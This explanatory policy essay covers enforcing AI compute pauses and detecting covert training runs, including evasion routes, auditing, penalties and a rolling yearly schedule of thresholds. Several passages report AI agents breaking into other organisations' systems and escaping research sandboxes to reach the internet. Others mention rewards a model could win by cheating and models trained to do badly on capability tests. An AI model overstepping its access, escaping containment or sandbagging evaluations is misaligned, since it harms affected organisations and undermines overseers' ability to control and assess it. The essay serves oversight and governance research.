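# Enforcing Compute Pauses and Detecting Covert Training Runs: Incentives and Verification

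## What a compute pause forbids and how it can be broken

A compute pause is a rule that stops or caps the use of large amounts of computing to train more capable AI models. "Compute" means the processing itself or the chips that do it. Proposals range from a stop of a few weeks inside one company to an international halt of several decades, and most supporters worry that developers will build systems nobody can control before anyone knows how to make them safe. Under any of these proposals, a developer that keeps training in secret gains on those who have stopped, so a pause depends on detecting covert training runs or making them not worth the risk.

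The subject became less hypothetical in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI committed to two weeks without reinforcement learning. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning work on unreleased models for several weeks (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, took up this call in its recommendations to Congress.

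### Training, inference and the size of a run

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training is the computation that sets these weights. The computer repeatedly runs data through the model, compares the output with what it should have been, and adjusts the weights slightly. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question, without changing the weights.

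Reinforcement learning complicates the distinction between training and inference because it involves both. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing a piece of code, a checker scores them, and the scores are used to update the weights. Updating the weights makes this training, but much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. A chip generating them has much the same workload as a chip serving customers.

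The usual measure of a run is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single step of arithmetic. Roughly,

$$\text{total FLOP} = N \times r \times u \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $r$ the peak operations per second of each chip, $u$ the fraction of that peak the run achieves, and $t$ the time in seconds. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second; a week at that rate comes to $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. It is easy to confuse FLOP with FLOP per second. FLOP measures a run, FLOP per second measures a machine, and a pause can limit either.

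Chips differ in speed, so people drafting rules count them in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates a halt, would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and let people own as many as 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. The chip limit supports the training limit, because 16 H100s would take about two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP at full speed and about four years at half speed. The most powerful models of 2024 took roughly $10^{25}$ FLOP, ten times the proposed ceiling.

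Researchers disagree about which computation to count toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first large run that creates the model, because later rounds of adjustment usually added around 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. Scher and colleagues count anything that optimises a model's weights, including reinforcement learning. Counting only pre-training is reasonable for a filter that helps regulators choose which models to look at, which is what Heim and Koessler were designing. But it would leave a large loophole in a pause, since a developer could keep improving a model it already had. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such later work can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Both companies paused reinforcement learning in 2026, which also suggests that a pause should count it.

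### Why the rules attach to compute

Compute is easier to control than algorithms or datasets, which anyone can copy, because a frontier training run needs thousands of physical chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes the same case, noting that the compute behind frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade, that outsiders can count and withhold chips, and that one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones. Large installations are also easy to notice. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points to their heat, electricity use and hardware import records, and the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* compares the biggest data centres to small cities that use whole power plants' worth of electricity.

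A compute pause mostly doesn't cover ordinary computers. An H100 costs about $40,000, and delays and memory limits make a group of small chips much less useful than their combined speed suggests, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains.

Another advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate a training run's FLOP before it starts, whereas capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. This helps anyone who wants to prevent a model from being built rather than regulate it afterwards.

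Governments have written compute thresholds into rules before. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes $10^{25}$ FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports above $10^{26}$. Crossing those thresholds meant notifying officials and testing the model. A pause instead forbids training above a threshold, even though Heim and Koessler think compute is too crude a proxy for risk to determine by itself what a developer must do. It is crude because some large models are harmless and some small ones may not be. Scher and colleagues accept this crudeness so that they can act early. They would set the limit low because nobody can predict at what size dangerous abilities will appear. They also concede that a fixed limit becomes outdated. By the estimate they use, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability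 falls by a factor of three each year, so their treaty also restricts research into better algorithms.

### The choices that define a pause

A pause can restrict training techniques and chips as well as run size. Under the Scher draft, runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need approval and monitoring and may use only techniques from an approved list, while smaller runs are unrestricted. The draft also requires anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to keep them in a monitored facility.

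A rule can also cap the share of a company's compute that goes to development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring US companies to use a minimum share of their compute, for instance 70%, on inference for outside customers. A 100% minimum would amount to a pause, because any chip not serving a customer would have to sit idle. The group also considers limits on capability, such as a rule that companies may use a model in their own AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Capability is closer than FLOP to what people fear, but it is harder to measure, and a company might train its models to do badly on capability tests.

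Pauses also differ in whom they bind. The pauses of summer 2026 bound only the companies that announced them. A national law binds every developer in the country, and a treaty binds states, which must then control the developers on their territory. The fewer developers a pause binds, the sooner outsiders catch up. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, reasoning that Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and methods and would have less to learn from during a pause. Both figures are informed guesses, but they imply that a country cannot pause alone for long without losing its lead.

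A pause can end on a fixed date, when a condition is met, or through some combination of the two. OpenAI's pause had a fixed term. Anthropic kept some of its high-risk work suspended until staff had reviewed it by hand or improved the monitoring tools. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* combines a date with a condition by proposing that the permitted run size rise every 1 January, unless no model of the current size has passed its safety assessment. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt in place until, among other things, research on keeping AI systems under control had a years-long record of success, which they accept could take decades. A fixed date is easy to verify but may arrive while the danger is still there. A condition requires somebody to decide that it has been met, and the parties may not agree on who that should be.

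### Three ways to break one

Wasil and colleagues distinguish unauthorised training runs from unauthorised data centres. It helps to treat runs spread over many small sites as a third case, because detecting them would require looking for different signs.

The simplest violation takes place at a declared site, a data centre that the verifier knows about and may inspect. The violator declares the chips but disguises what they are used for. This is possible because, as MIRI's *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements points out, most chips that run models can also train them. More subtly, under a customers-only rule, a developer could "sell" inference to a friendly firm, which would generate and grade millions of attempts and send the useful ones back as training data. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data. It also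 expects some companies to stockpile data for use once the pause ends, which may not break any rule.

Someone who builds a hidden data centre can train as they like inside it, but they must conceal the building, the chips, the power supply and the waste heat. Wasil and colleagues list ways to do this, including building underground, pumping heat into a large body of water, placing the data centre inside a power plant, and using older chips that customs records would not reveal. The amount of computing that could be hidden this way is the most contested number in the debate.

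The remaining route is to train one model across many sites, each too small to attract attention. Chips in a large run normally exchange updates constantly over very fast connections, so they are usually kept in one place. MIRI warns that close monitoring of big data centres gives violators a reason to find ways around this constraint, and engineers have already been finding some for legitimate purposes. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a Google DeepMind method that sends only part of the model's weights between sites at a time and cuts the required bandwidth about a hundredfold. The company Prime Intellect had already trained a 10-billion-parameter model with an open version of an earlier method. These models are small by frontier standards, so they show that the technique works but not whether it would work at the scale a serious violator needs. Scher and colleagues close the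 legal loophole by treating chips as a single cluster whenever they are networked to work on a job together, however far apart they are, but inspectors would still have to find such a cluster.

### Companies and states

Enforcement depends heavily on who is cheating. When a company deceives its own government, the government has the advantage because it can send in the police, demand electricity records and protect an employee who talks to a journalist. MIRI observes that companies also tend to be less willing than states to break the law, which would make some verification tools excessive for domestic use. The AI Futures Project suggests that, with harsh enough penalties, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to check how a company uses its compute, though it would still prefer on-site auditors.

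A state that deceives another state about a pause controls its own police, can pressure the grid operator and the press, and decides where foreign inspectors can go. Wasil and colleagues note that outsiders may have to obtain its grid data through espionage, and that a determined violator can cut its employees off from anyone they might tell. The state can also tamper with chips before or after they reach the data centre. The AI Futures Project concludes from this that if the United States and China had to pause without preparation, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips, because neither could quickly prove that it was using them only for permitted work. A company that cheats with its government's quiet approval should be grouped with states that cheat, because the officials who ought to catch it are helping it.

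### What a would-be cheater weighs

Cheating is tempting when the gain from a successful covert run outweighs the burden of hiding it plus the expected penalty, which is the penalty for being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught.

For a company, the gain from breaking a pause is commercial. Fortune describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to look careful without slowing so much that customers leave for a more capable rival, while both reportedly prepare to sell shares at valuations around a trillion dollars. A state may hope for a military or economic lead. Concealment costs money and reduces the gain, because a scattered or undersized operation trains more slowly and may be found before it has produced anything useful. Penalties deter only if somebody can impose them. A court can fine a company or jail its managers. Against a large state, the Scher draft proposes diplomacy, sanctions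 and visa bans, then steps to disrupt the project, though other governments might well hesitate to take those steps against a nuclear power.

A leader's incentive to break a pause also depends on what they believe about AI. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence built too early would probably kill everyone, including its makers. A leader who agreed would see little gain in building it first. One who thought the danger was exaggerated would want to get there first, and would suspect the other side of wanting the same.

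### Five positions

- The AI Futures Project's stopgap proposal is a short pause at known data centres, which the US government could order almost at once by making companies devote all their compute to outside customers.
- *Rolling Thresholds* would put developers on a fixed schedule of registered plans, yearly size limits and a common submission date of 30 June, so that nobody gains by finishing early.
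- Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, enforced through worldwide control of AI chips and limits on research.
- In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by slowing progress in algorithms and opening AI research to public view, while declared computing keeps growing.
- Sceptics think a pause unenforceable or harmful: the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, calls it a category error to count and cap AI like a weapon, and Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) recalls the US government's decades-long attempt to keep strong encryption from civilians.

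## The case for a short pause at known data centres

A government that wanted to stop frontier training for a few weeks would already know where it happens. The largest runs take place in a few enormous data centres, and the companies that use them tend to publicise this. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that most AI runs on) at Stargate, its data-centre programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

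A developer who meant to carry on in secret would need somewhere else to do it, and a short pause leaves very little time to build it. Suppose the pause lasts eight weeks, or 4.8 million seconds, and the violator runs H100s at 40% of their peak speed. To reach $10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly the size of the most powerful models of 2024, the number of chips it would need is

$$N = \frac{10^{25}}{(9.9 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (4.8 \times 10^{6})} \approx 5{,}300$$

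These would cost over $200 million, and the result would be a model on the scale of those from two years ago. The chips would also have to be running on the first day. A violator who spent six of the eight weeks fitting out a building would need four times as many chips.

Companies have had little reason to hide a data centre so far, because there has been no rule to evade, although a hidden site could already exist. This lack of incentive is probably the best argument for a pause with little warning.

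The calculation assumes that the violator starts from nothing. But a company that copied its newest model's weights to a few hundred rented chips could skip pre-training and go straight to reinforcement learning, which might achieve something useful in eight weeks. So "known data centres" has to include capacity the company rents from others.

A short pause would also give up little of the American lead over China, at least compared with the alternatives. The AI Futures Project puts the raw lead at about four to eight months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. An eight-week pause would use up part of either lead. The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China seemed about to overtake it,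 and that a pause might even protect the lead if companies used the time to make their models harder to steal.

Developers can get a fair amount done in a few weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, for about a month. During the freeze its staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could win by cheating, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Repairs like these don't establish that the next model will be safe, but they are the sort of work that developers put off while they are racing, and a short pause gives them time to do it.

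### Serving customers and nothing else

The AI Futures Project's first option for slowing American developers, from August 2026, would implement such a pause by restricting how companies use their chips. It sets the customer minimum at 100%, so a company that normally divides its chips between training, experiments, safety research, running models for its own staff and serving the public could use them only to serve the public.

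A pause on all training would be easier for an auditor to police than a FLOP limit, because any training would be a violation. The auditor would not have to work out how large a run was or what it was for. The AI Futures Project also thinks the rule would be hard to abuse. It would bind all frontier companies equally, and an official who took a bribe to overlook forbidden computing would be easier to expose than a risk assessor who skewed a judgement. During the pause, the companies would keep earning money from the models they already have.

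The group believes the US government could order a short pause at known data centres with almost no preparation, although some of the group's proposals may need Congress. The pause would last until the government had rules that let training resume, such as a lower customer minimum. If catastrophic capabilities still seem far off, the group might skip the pause and go straight to those rules.

The rule's biggest drawback is that it would hinder safety research, much of which needs chips. When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it set teams of AI agents to break out of its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, and staff then fixed those flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A strict customers-only rule would have forbidden that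 exercise. The AI Futures Project would like to allow safety work during a pause, but expects regulators to struggle to distinguish it from capabilities work. An exemption for safety research would therefore require regulators to make a difficult distinction that the simple rule avoids.

### Auditors, whistleblowers and penalties

Someone has to check that the customers are real. The AI Futures Project would give this job to auditors from the government or an independent body, who would work inside the company with the access of a privileged employee. They would confirm that the compute a company records as customer inference is actually used for it, and that the company is complying with the bans on purchased data and customer data.

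Something close to this arrangement now exists. In October 2026 Anthropic gave what it calls employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because details of its compute and training are commercially sensitive, but that it can let evaluators see more. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

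The agreement also denies METR access to customer data, which would make a customers-only pause harder to audit. An auditor who suspected that a customer was a front for the company's own research would want to know who was buying and what happened to the outputs. Billing records would show the buyer but probably not whether graded data was coming back. Anthropic itself chose METR, and experts quoted by CNA worry about whether evaluators chosen by the companies are independent. A government imposing a pause could appoint the auditors and write their access into law.

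The AI Futures Project's fallback of whistleblowers and harsh penalties might work, because a company can hardly run a large training job at a known site without many engineers noticing. But those engineers have to feel safe reporting it, and a dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 suggests that some might not. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom it suspected of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI says that they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, as The Indian Express reported in *OpenAI defends firing of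 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Whichever account is right, a careful employee might now hesitate to speak to an outsider. A pause that relied on staff reports would need a legal right for staff to report and a named official to receive the reports.

The penalties would also have to be large. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company worth around a trillion dollars might accept a modest fine in exchange for a six-week head start, so the penalties probably have to fall on executives personally or put the company's right to train at risk.

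### Data made early and research that needs no chips

The AI Futures Project acknowledges two loopholes in its rule. One is that companies could legally generate data before a pause. A company that saw a pause coming could use its chips to produce and score reinforcement-learning attempts, store the good ones, and then comply with the pause by serving customers for eight weeks. When the pause ended, it would start training with a good part of the work already done.

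The stockpile would be less useful than fresh data, because reinforcement learning usually works best on attempts by the current version of a model, and the weights change as training proceeds. Some of it would stay useful, such as worked solutions that a later model could learn from. How much this matters depends mostly on how much notice companies get. With two days' notice they can store two days' output, but a bill that spends six months in Congress would give them six months to build the stockpile. A regulator could ban training on anything a company generated during the notice period, but auditors would then have to trace the origin of training data long after the pause ended.

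The other leak is that human researchers would keep finding ways to run models with less compute. A company with every chip serving customers has strong commercial reasons to do this, and plenty of real traffic to test its ideas on. The savings would carry over to training, since more efficient inference reduces the compute needed for each attempt. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, eight weeks of progress would cut the compute needed for a given capability by about 16%, and six months would cut it by about 42%. The true figures should be lower, because researchers couldn't run large experiments during the pause. A regulator can probably tolerate this leak over eight weeks, and it would be hard to close anyway without restricting what people may think about.

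### The pauses of 2023 and 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no major developer stopped.

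The pauses that did happen, in 2026, were shorter and covered less. OpenAI began pausing some of its work in the summer, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It first switched off frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued in the meantime, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, but *Path to Astra* (2026) reported four days later that the company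 was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI's next pause began around 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. The company suspended its riskier reinforcement learning and outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly suspended its own cybersecurity evaluations of them too. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August. In November the company went further and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)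 reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Amodei acknowledged it would make up for part of the delay. This resembles the leak through efficiency research, except that Anthropic's researchers could still use chips.

A company can also decide how long its pause lasts. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) points out that market pressure will affect how much time that is. Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may help to build its successors, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026) attributes the difference to competition and impatient investors.

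### Who could have checked

Almost everything known about these pauses comes from the companies. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Their remit did not include OpenAI's own repairs, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. An official told Axios that the White House knew about the delay to Astra's release because OpenAI had volunteered the information (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

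Outsiders were no better able to check the pause in September. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so for three weeks anyone relying on its announcements would probably have thought the pause was still on. In a separate review of OpenAI's systems, METR and Redwood had found security weaknesses. The company told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Electricity records wouldn't have shown whether training had stopped in August either, because a data centre that is serving customers and running small experiments still draws a great deal of power.

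Anthropic's November delay is the easiest of these claims to check. METR's staff had been working with the company's internal systems for several weeks by then, and a large pre-training run would be hard to hide from them. However, their agreed task is to assess risk, so certifying a pause would be a new task.

These episodes answer the common objection that a frontier company can't stop even briefly in the middle of a race. But they are poor evidence on whether anyone would catch a company that cheated, because a company that sets its own restrictions can relax them openly and has no need to break them in secret. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, as saying that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthropic has also asked for a verifiable mechanism.

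### What auditors must check and what they can ignore

To enforce a customers-only pause, auditors would need a list of all the chips that each company owns or rents, including those abroad and in other firms' data centres. There they would have to confirm that no job is updating a model's weights, that the customers are independent of the company, and that outputs aren't coming back as training data. Engineers are developing tools to prove that chips are running only inference, but in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against relying on them alone. For a domestic pause of a few weeks, auditors who can log in to the company's systems and question its staff might manage without such tools, but two rival governments probably couldn't. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training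 today would mean shutting data centres down.

Inspectors enforcing a short domestic pause wouldn't have to trace chips through the world's supply chains, search for secret construction sites, measure the models' capabilities or read anyone's research, because little of this could change the outcome within eight weeks. They could also ignore foreign developers, provided the pause used up only part of the American lead. Leaving these things unchecked during a second pause would be riskier, because a company that had been through one pause and expected another would have a reason to prepare a hidden site in advance.

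## The case for a fixed schedule with registration and submission deadlines

Companies that have been through one surprise pause will try to guess when the next is coming. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes publishing the dates in advance so that they don't have to guess. Larger training runs would become legal on a set day each year, and the finished models would be due by another. The author hopes this schedule would keep most of the thinking time that a pause provides while giving companies a commercial reason to comply.

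### The regulator's year

A company that wants to train a cutting-edge model first registers a plan, in which it predicts how the model will behave and states what would make it halt the run. On 1 January the regulator raises the limit on run size, and companies with registered plans may start training. All the models they submit by 30 June count as submitted at the same time.

The regulator then has six months to test the submitted models, using a changing set of evaluations, some perhaps secret. Rival companies might also get limited access, so that they could report faults they had already fixed in their own models. On 31 December the regulator approves for sale every model that behaved as predicted and showed no sign of deception, misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or other unsafe behaviour. Models that miss the June date are queued in order of submission.

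The cap rises again the next day. Safety researchers can spend the following year studying the approved models and building tests for their successors. If no model of the new size passes, the regulator postpones the next increase. Anyone may train models two or three generations behind the frontier without oversight, and companies may use approved models more or less as they like.

The author prefers a rising cap to a long freeze partly because of "overhang", the sudden jump in capability that can follow when a limit is lifted after chips and methods have accumulated during a pause. Under the schedule, developers can use the new chips only up to the next cap.

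The proposal relies on two incentives. First, developers gain nothing by finishing early, because a model completed in February goes on sale the same day as one completed in June. They therefore have no reason to skip safety checks to save a few weeks. Second, developers want access to the American market. Frontier runs are so expensive that the author thinks it would be foolish to pay for one if the resulting model couldn't be sold in the United States. Foreign drug companies similarly abandon drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration won't approve, even when their own regulators would. To make approval more valuable, the United States would regulate approved models lightly. It could also restrict chip exports to countries that refused to cooperate.

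Controlling market access is an easy way to enforce a rule. A company has to submit its model to the regulator before selling it, and the regulator can withhold approval if it finds evidence of cheating. But this has little effect on anyone who doesn't need American customers. The author assumes that developers elsewhere are content to copy the American leaders. Chinese companies that are only months behind and have a large market at home may not be content to do so. A government that wants a model for its army doesn't need permission to sell it.

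### A three-month run and an eight-month run

The claim that finishing early earns nothing is easiest to test with two imaginary firms. If a run takes $T$ months and the window between the rise in the cap and the submission date is $W$ months, the head start a firm needs in order to submit on time is

$$h = \max(0,\ T - W)$$

Under the proposal, $W$ is six months. A firm whose run takes three months can start as late as 1 April and still submit on 30 June. If it started secretly in October, it would have a finished model by New Year but couldn't sell it any sooner, so it would be taking a risk with no benefit.

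A firm whose run takes eight months would finish at the end of August if it started legally on 1 January. To meet the June date, it would have to start by 1 November, two months before the cap rises.

How tempting this is depends on how the regulator treats late models, and the proposal specifies only their order. If testing begins on arrival and takes six months, the firm gets approval at the end of February, two months after its rivals. If the regulator finishes the June batch first, testing begins in January and the firm gets approval at the end of June, six months after them.

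Suppose that the only penalty for an early start is exclusion until the next round, whose models go on sale a year after this one's. Let $d$ be the delay in months that an honest firm would suffer and $p$ the chance that the regulator catches a cheat. Cheating gains $d$ months of sales if it works and loses $12 - d$ months if it fails, so it stops being worthwhile when

$$p\,(12 - d) > (1 - p)\,d, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{d}{12}$$

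To deter cheating, the regulator has to catch one cheat in six if the delay is two months, and one in two if it is six months. So the regulator could reduce the temptation considerably just by testing late models promptly. The calculation leaves out fines and treats every month of sales as equally valuable. The first months on the market are probably worth more, which would make cheating somewhat more attractive.

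The eight-month firm may also be able to meet the deadline legally by using a third more chips, which would shorten the run to six months. It pays for the same number of chip-months either way, so renting the extra chips shouldn't cost much more, if they are available. The firms most tempted to start early are those that can't get more chips. A regulator could often identify them from their registered plans. If a firm can't finish its planned run by June on the chips it has declared, the regulator has a reason to visit in November.

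Changing the rules would affect the two firms as follows:

| Rule | Three-month run | Eight-month run | What the regulator has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rises 1 January, models due 30 June | Starts by 1 April | Submits in August, or starts secretly on 1 November | That the new runs did not begin before 1 January |
| Longer window: cap rises 1 November | Same choice, with two more months to spare | Starts legally on 1 November | That the new runs did not begin before 1 November |
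| Later date: models due 31 August | Starts by 1 June | Starts legally on 1 January | That the new runs did not begin before 1 January |
| Original dates with a check on start times | No change | Submits in August, or finds more chips | When each model's training began |

Either way of lengthening the window has a drawback. If the cap rises in November, companies begin the next generation before the regulator has finished testing the last one. If models are due at the end of August, the regulator has four months for testing instead of six, unless approval is delayed to February. In both cases, a firm with a ten-month run faces the choice that the eight-month firm faced before. Checking start times avoids this, but it requires records of chip activity that the company can't rewrite afterwards.

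The June deadline also gives some firms a reason to rush, because the schedule removes the reward for speed only from firms with time to spare. A firm that expects to finish on 10 July could lose up to six months of sales by being ten days late, so it has a strong reason to skip its last round of checks. Firms certain to miss the deadline then race one another for places in the queue.

It also matters whether the rule restricts when a run begins or how large it has become. Suppose the cap triples each January and the eight-month firm trains at a steady rate from 1 November. By New Year it has done a quarter of its run, and the old cap is a third of the new one, so it could begin under the old cap and continue under the new one without ever exceeding the limit in force. With these numbers, any steady run of up to nine months would fit. The proposal seems to rule this out by having the new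 runs "commence" in January, but allowing it might be sensible. The run would stay within the old cap until the new one took effect, and inspectors would only need to check each declared run's total on 31 December, instead of proving that nobody had started.

### Raising the cap a little at a time

A reader of the proposal asked why the cap should jump once a year when the regulator could raise it smoothly or in small weekly or monthly steps. The author agreed that smaller steps might make the tests more reliable, because each new model would be closer in size to those on which researchers had developed the tests. But the author thought that companies would then rush to launch their models before they became outdated, and that the regulator would lose the chance to evaluate models side by side.

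The first objection holds for a cap that simply rises. If the cap triples over a year in equal monthly percentage steps, it grows by about a third during a three-month run and doubles during an eight-month run. By the time the slower firm submits its model, the cap allows one twice as large.

However, the reader wanted to keep a fixed interval for training and evaluation and only let companies start at different times. If every model went on sale exactly a year after its registered start, a company would still gain nothing by finishing in three months. A company that missed its slot could take the next one a month later, so it would have much less reason to cheat than if it faced a single annual deadline. The reader's version seems to create better incentives than the original.

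Staggered starts would be harder to inspect, though. With a single opening day, no run above the old cap should exist anywhere on 31 December, so inspectors can check every declared site against the same limit. If starts were staggered, large runs would always be under way, each with its own legal size and start date, and inspectors would have to match every run to its registration throughout the year.

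### What the schedule leaves unwatched

All of this assumes that companies train models to sell them. A company can also use a model privately, without approval for sale, to write code, run experiments or design its successor. A reader of *Rolling Thresholds* warned that a developer close to a breakthrough might continue with no intention of submitting the model. A model that did existing work with a tenth or a hundredth of the resources would give the company a large commercial lead even if the company never submitted it.

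This gives the three-month firm a reason to start early after all. If it starts on 1 January, it finishes the model by the end of March and can use it privately for nine months before approval. If it starts secretly the previous October, it gets twelve months. The extra three months are worth more the better the model is at AI research.

The regulator could close this gap by forbidding internal use until the approval date, which would have to be the same for every company. The AI Futures Project's idea of making companies wait nine months after a model finishes training would reward whoever finished first, because their wait would end first. Even with a common date, auditors would have to read the company's usage logs and separate real work from safety testing, which also involves running the model.

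Small runs are another gap, as the author acknowledges. Suppose that the cap triples each year and that better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues assume. A run two generations behind the frontier is a ninth of the permitted size. With a year's better methods, it matches last year's biggest legal run, which was three times as large. Anyone could then build, without oversight, roughly what the regulator had approved the day before the cap rose, so a two-year deregulation lag is in effect a one-year lag. In reply to a similar objection, the author said that regulators can probably control total compute, but that they would not be trusted to recognise a new algorithmic advance.

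The schedule could also become an indefinite pause, because the cap stays where it is if no model of the new size passes. The author says the worst outcome is delay, since all models are deregulated after two generations, but no new generation arrives while the cap is stuck. The reader who warned about unsubmitted models also expected regulators to halt progress indefinitely near superintelligence, because every model would by then be at least somewhat dangerous. A company that shared this expectation would have less to lose by cheating, since the regulator could exclude it only from future rounds, and there might never be one.

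### Notice before a pause

With a one-off pause, too, announcing the start date in advance gives companies time to train first. Suppose a company normally uses half its chips for training and half for serving customers, and the government gives eight weeks' notice of an eight-week pause. The company could use all its chips for training during the notice period and all of them for serving customers during the pause. After sixteen weeks, it would have done as much training and served as many requests as it would have without the pause.

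No company could do this fully, because customers wouldn't wait eight weeks and a run can't always use twice as many chips at short notice. But a company could recover some of the lost training without breaking any rule, in addition to stockpiling data as described earlier.

Laws are often more lenient toward things that existed before they took effect. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but companies whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Two extra years to prepare documents are unlikely to lead a company to reschedule a training run, but the right to keep and sell a model trained just before a pause would be worth far more.

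A government could impose a pause without notice, or it could announce the pause in advance and count any training done after the announcement against the limit. With no notice, inspectors only have to establish that training has stopped. If the limit counts from the announcement, they must also establish how much computation each run had done by that day, probably months later and from the company's own records. Some notice may be unavoidable, since a legislature debates in public and inspectors need time to locate the chips.

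### Declaring chips

A deadline for declaring chips reduces what an inspector has to prove. Without one, an inspector who finds a warehouse full of AI chips must show that somebody used them for forbidden training. Once the deadline has passed, the law can treat possession of undeclared chips as the offence, or presume that they were for forbidden training unless the owner can show otherwise. The inspector then needs to prove only that the chips exist, that they are undeclared, and who controls them.

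An amnesty before the date would make this fairer and more effective. Some owners will have smuggled chips or bought them through front companies, and they won't declare them if that means prosecution. The amnesty should cover only chips acquired before the government announced it. Otherwise people will smuggle in more, expecting to make them legal. Governments shouldn't repeat it often, because owners would learn to wait for the next one. Honest owners will make mistakes in their inventories, so a presumption of guilt needs some tolerance for small discrepancies and a way to correct them. The Scher draft goes beyond declaration and would have countries move their chips into monitored facilities.

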